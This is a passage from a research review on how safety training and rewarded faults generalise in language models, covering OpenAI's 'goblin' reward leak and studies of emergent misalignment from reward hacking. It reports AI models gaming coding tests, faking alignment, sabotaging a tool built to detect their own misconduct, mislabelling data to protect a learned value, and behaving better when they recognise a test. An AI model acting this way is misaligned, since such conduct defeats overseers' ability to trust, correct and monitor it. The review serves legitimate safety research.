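| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the team searched for scenarios that produced failures and tuned them against particular models. The samples were also small, and 5 runs out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. The results do show that newer Claude models, trained with the improved methods, still misbehave in some agentic situations their developers had not prepared them for, though none of the Claude models hid its interference.

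A value can carry over to a new situation and still cause trouble. Lynch's team asked Claude models to label conversations in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was that the model had not complied. When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse such requests, five Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the label for compliance would be used this way, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%.

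Anthropic's constitution would have allowed the judges to decline to label the conversations, but they gave false answers to defend a value they had learned. Stricter instructions reduced the rate to between 7% and 23%. Other companies' models had much lower rates, but this does not show that they are better judges, because the team chose conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend. The result is still a concern for RLHF with AI feedback, because labels like these determine what the next model learns.

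Models may also have behaved well in the older tests partly because they recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it was in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

### Whether larger models need less coverage

If pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to know, larger models should apply good behaviour to a wider range of situations after training on the same safety data. Nobody has tested this directly. Kutasov's team worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about scale. One comparison suggests the opposite, since Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour than the smaller Sonnet 4. The team therefore used Sonnet 4 to write the training data.

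Comparisons of open models show no dependable benefit from size. In Gupta's table, the largest model's gap is neither the smallest nor the largest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, and in most open model families the larger models were more vulnerable to attack. In *aiXamine* (2026), how developers trained a model after pretraining mattered more than its size, although very small models seemed unable to learn complex safety behaviour.

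Some evidence suggests that size helps once a model has the right training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested open models with adversarial prompts in agentic scenarios. Moral training cut the average damage from these prompts by about four-fifths in a 27-billion-parameter model. The results for 9-billion-parameter models pointed the same way but were less certain. The training also lowered the larger model's accuracy on a standard set of ethics questions from 78% to 66.5%.

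Most of these comparisons vary the safety training as well as the model's size, or measure resistance to attack instead of behaviour on ordinary new tasks. They give little reason to expect that greater size alone would have closed Claude 4's gap. They also cannot show how much less data a larger model might have needed once Anthropic knew what to teach.

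## Whether a rewarded fault stays where it was learned

Anthropic's advice data changed how a model behaved in situations the data never described. A fault that training rewards by mistake might spread in the same way. Training adjusts one set of parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a change that raises the reward on one kind of prompt can alter behaviour on others. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't capture this effect, because it sets the probabilities for each prompt separately. Under that formula, a reward that applied to only one kind of prompt would leave responses to all other prompts unchanged.

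A model may repeat a rewarded fault in new situations, or learning that fault may lead to different and worse ones. OpenAI has documented a mostly harmless case of the first. The main evidence for the second comes from an Anthropic experiment that other researchers have only partly replicated.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across them a few times. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the increases especially alarming.

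Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's standing instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training responses that contained the creature words with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score those with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

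Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. For example, a tenfold increase might take mentions from one in 100 responses to one in 10 with the instructions, and from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without them.

The growth was less even in everyday use. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The habit seems to have spread most to personalities with a tone similar to Nerdy's, or perhaps the more businesslike instructions for Efficient and Professional held it back.

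The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with other creatures, in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. In its coding tool, Codex, it also instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures unless they were relevant.

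OpenAI's account includes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so it cannot show how much of the growth elsewhere came from that reward rather than from reused examples or other causes. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because uses of the word "goblin" can be counted. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, the overconfidence could spread in the same way but would be harder to trace, because no single word identifies it.

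### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks would lead to other misconduct. They told a pretrained model about ways to pass tests without solving the problem, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described these hacks and were written to resemble ordinary pretraining data. They then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic used for training and that were vulnerable to the hacks.

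The model learned to hack, as the team expected. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the team as saying that other kinds of misconduct appeared at the same point. The model reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the team had it work on the code for the research project itself, it wrote a deliberately weak version of a tool for detecting its own misconduct.

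Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow fault leads it to misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. Later that year, MacDiarmid's team showed that it can also arise when a model learns to exploit its reward, even without examples of harmful behaviour to copy.

### Why one fault might bring others

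MacDiarmid's team think the link comes from pretraining. Cheating often appears alongside other bad conduct in the texts a model learns from, so training that makes cheating more likely may also make the other bad conduct more likely.

An invented example shows how a rewarded fault could spread. Suppose a model writes as a trustworthy assistant 99% of the time and as an untrustworthy one 1% of the time. The trustworthy assistant cheats on 0.1% of coding tasks and the untrustworthy one on 50%. The untrustworthy assistant then produces 83% of the cheating responses. Rewarding cheating would therefore mostly reinforce the untrustworthy character, including its behavior outside coding.

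If the prompt permits the hack and the trustworthy assistant uses it on 40% of tasks, the untrustworthy assistant produces only about 1% of the responses that use the hack. Training still teaches the model to hack, but it no longer favours the untrustworthy assistant.

A model could in principle learn to cheat only where cheating is rewarded. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn a narrow fault without general misconduct if a KL penalty is added to the training loss. Without that penalty, training favours general misconduct, which achieves a lower loss and better withstands disturbances to the model's internal representations. This helps explain why a fault may spread even though the reward gives no incentive for it to do so.

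### Good behaviour in chat and misconduct with tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with ordinary RLHF on chat prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misconduct fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but on some agentic tests up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained. The model also continued to sabotage the research project.

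Claude 4 had a similar gap, but in this experiment the team knew what had caused the misconduct. RLHF corrected the behaviour that its prompts covered, so a developer who tested the resulting model only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Dubiński's team looked for the same pattern in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On standard questions, almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format answers like code, the rate was ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

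Mixing the two kinds of data concealed much more misconduct. With insecure code making up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the code format raised this to 22.3%. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the format alone brought out the wider misconduct. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, so they are limited evidence about commercial training runs. They do show that a low rate of misconduct on ordinary questions can depend on their phrasing.

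### Three remedies

MacDiarmid's team found three effective remedies. The most direct was to close the loopholes in the training environments that allowed hacking. Partial repairs also helped. When hacking failed in half of the cases, the wider misconduct fell by about half. Deleting examples of hacking from the training data while leaving the loopholes open did not help.

Developers could also make the RLHF prompts more varied, so that safety training covers more than ordinary chat. They could do this without knowing which hack the model has learned. However, they would need evaluators that can recognise good behaviour in agentic tasks, and reward models have often judged these tasks poorly.

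The third remedy was to tell the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even in tests that did not include the permission. Anthropic has said it began using the method to train Claude.

The timing of the permission appears to matter. When MacDiarmid's team added it to records of finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, misconduct persisted, especially in agentic tests. In the version that worked, the permission was already in the prompt when the model made its attempts. The invented example suggests that this is because permission given in advance changes which responses the model produces, while permission added later does not.

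A prompt that permits a fault during training can later trigger other misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later repeated that prompt word for word, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from a different model's. Similar but harmless prompts had no such effect when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers.

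In another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate under the repeated prompt from 18.4% in the standard version of the experiment to 3.1%. In Anthropic's training, the model both learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering, which may be why the method worked better there.

Giving the model permission to hack also doesn't stop it from hacking. In the exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, the critic Oliver Habryka points out that developers can't just declare hacking acceptable when a task is crucial. The method limits what else the model learns from a bad reward, but someone still has to correct the reward.

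### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers could not use Anthropic's model or its training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used programming contest problems with three known hacks. They revealed the hacks to the models through prompt hints, about 70,000 synthetic documents, or both.

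All four models learned to hack in most of the runs with hints. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did. Wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst model trained with documents alone averaged a misconduct rate of 12.8% across six tests, mostly because of one test in which it could benefit by framing a colleague and did so 65% of the time. It averaged 2.4% on the other five. The comparison model, which had the same training without the loopholes, also became slightly worse, which makes the effect of hacking less certain.

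Permission did not clearly help in this experiment. On two of the tests, misconduct was highest among models trained with one of the altered prompts. Golechha and colleagues tried these prompts on only one 7-billion-parameter model. They also used a KL penalty, which later runs suggested may itself have reduced the wider misconduct they were trying to prevent.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments without giving them any information about hacks, so the models had to find the loopholes themselves. Both learned to hack often, and they also cheated more in some environments not used in training. But on the six tests from MacDiarmid's study, misconduct stayed close to zero, except on one test that the original Kimi model also sometimes failed.

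Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to make the problem worse by telling the model partway through training that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. Hacking dropped briefly, then recovered as the reward kept favouring it. The model had learned to ignore an explicit moral instruction, yet its wider behaviour hardly changed. They think their models learned a collection of tricks and only a weak tendency to look for new ones. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up.

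The most recent replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found a clearer positive result. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, and included hints about the hacks in the prompt. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on a range of evaluations, but the others did not. When the prompt permitted hacking, misconduct stayed close to the level of models that did not hack.

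They then tried to give the permission earlier by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model's answers described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of that difference predated reinforcement learning, because the documents had made the model worse on one test.

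Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. Documents could also link hacking to a way of reasoning. When the documents described hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that later learned to hack also reasoned that way about ethics more often. A model's statements about a fault may therefore be a poor guide to how learning that fault will change the model.

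### Which differences could explain the results

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How the models learned of the hacks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | A pretrained Anthropic model | Documents or hints | Strong across all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Documents, hints or both | Inconsistent |
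| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Trial and error | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with or without documents | Clear increase |

Telling a model about the hacks may matter because it labels them as cheating. A model that finds a shortcut on its own might learn it as just another coding technique. The description does not have to come from documents, since hints in the prompt were enough for MacDiarmid's team and for Jose and Stastny, but some description could still be necessary.

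GPT-OSS 120B, which was tested in two of the experiments, complicates this explanation. It showed almost no wider misconduct when it found the hacks itself, and only a minimal increase when Golechha's team gave it hints. When the team gave it both hints and documents, its misconduct score fell. Something about this model or its earlier training seems to protect it, at least in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples can still make it broadly misaligned, as Yudelson and Ivanov found with both of their models.

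Previous safety training might provide that protection, but Llama 3.3 was also a finished chat model and still became worse. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that models trained to reason at length are less susceptible. That fits the results for Llama, which is not a reasoning model, and GPT-OSS, which is. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers made versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned by directly rewarding harmful answers during reinforcement learning.

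Variety may also matter. A model that can always use one of three hacks might learn a general habit of cheating, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's environments required many different tricks. They doubt this is the main explanation, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied.

The measurements also differ. Golechha's team found that the original graders sometimes mistook confused or irrelevant answers from small models for misconduct, so the team used a stricter grader, which lowered the rates. Dubiński's experiments suggest that Yudelson and Ivanov may have missed misconduct that appears only in prompts resembling the training tasks. Published results may also exaggerate how often faults spread. Another reader of the post said that several private attempts to produce wider misconduct through reward hacking had failed, and that nobody had published them.

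### Whether model size matters

None of the four experiments isolates the effect of model size. Golechha's team came closest, but their results were mixed. With hints, the highest average misconduct rate was 4.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 6.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. With documents, the smaller model scored 10.0% and 12.8% in its two runs, and the larger one scored 5.7% and 6.3%. Jose and Stastny used only one model and say they do not know whether size would change their result.

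More evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley's team report that misconduct spreads more in larger and more capable models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 misbehaved more than GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini was hardly affected. Other teams found more misconduct in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in one with 8 billion.

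Betley's team think a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the examples, which weaker models do badly. If the same is true of hacked rewards, better understanding would make this failure worse, contrary to what optimists expect of pretraining. But larger models may also be better at telling which situations a reward applies to, and these comparisons do not test that. The effect can also occur in small models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites earlier work that produced it with harmful advice in a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

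### From coding tests to human ratings

In all four experiments, the model exploited coding tests, not human ratings. Passing a test without solving the problem is clearly cheating, particularly when the prompt describes the trick. The faults that raters reward are often less clearly cheating. An answer can be flattering, too long or too confident without suggesting a malicious author, so rewarding it might spread that habit without causing worse ones. Hiding an error from a rater is closer to cheating and might have wider effects. None of these studies trained a model on ordinary human preferences and measured what else it learned.

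The OpenAI experiment with o3-mini is somewhat closer to RLHF, because another model graded each answer. Some graders rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, while models trained with graders that rewarded good answers never became misaligned. But the researchers told the bad graders to prefer harmful answers, whereas when a human rater prefers a harmful answer, it is usually by mistake.

Models may learn wider misconduct even without being rewarded for obvious harm. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes an experiment in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained open models by reinforcement learning with an AI grader and found that plausibly harmless rewards were enough to produce wider misconduct. The same paper points out that none of this earlier work studied the reward model itself, which leaves open whether a bias that raters showed only on medical questions could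 affect how a reward model scored legal ones.

Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Their model outperformed one given the same amount of training without this data on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. They had not prepared the model with synthetic documents.

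When they rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, behaviour also improved on tests unrelated to health. When they left out conversations about health and science, answers to health questions still improved. These results support the optimists' view that training can bring out good conduct well beyond the situations it covers. They also show that reinforcement learning can change behaviour broadly without documents or hints, so the absence of these cannot fully explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result. But how widely a rewarded behaviour applies may matter more than whether it is good or bad, since honesty is relevant to almost any conversation and a trick for passing a coding test is not.
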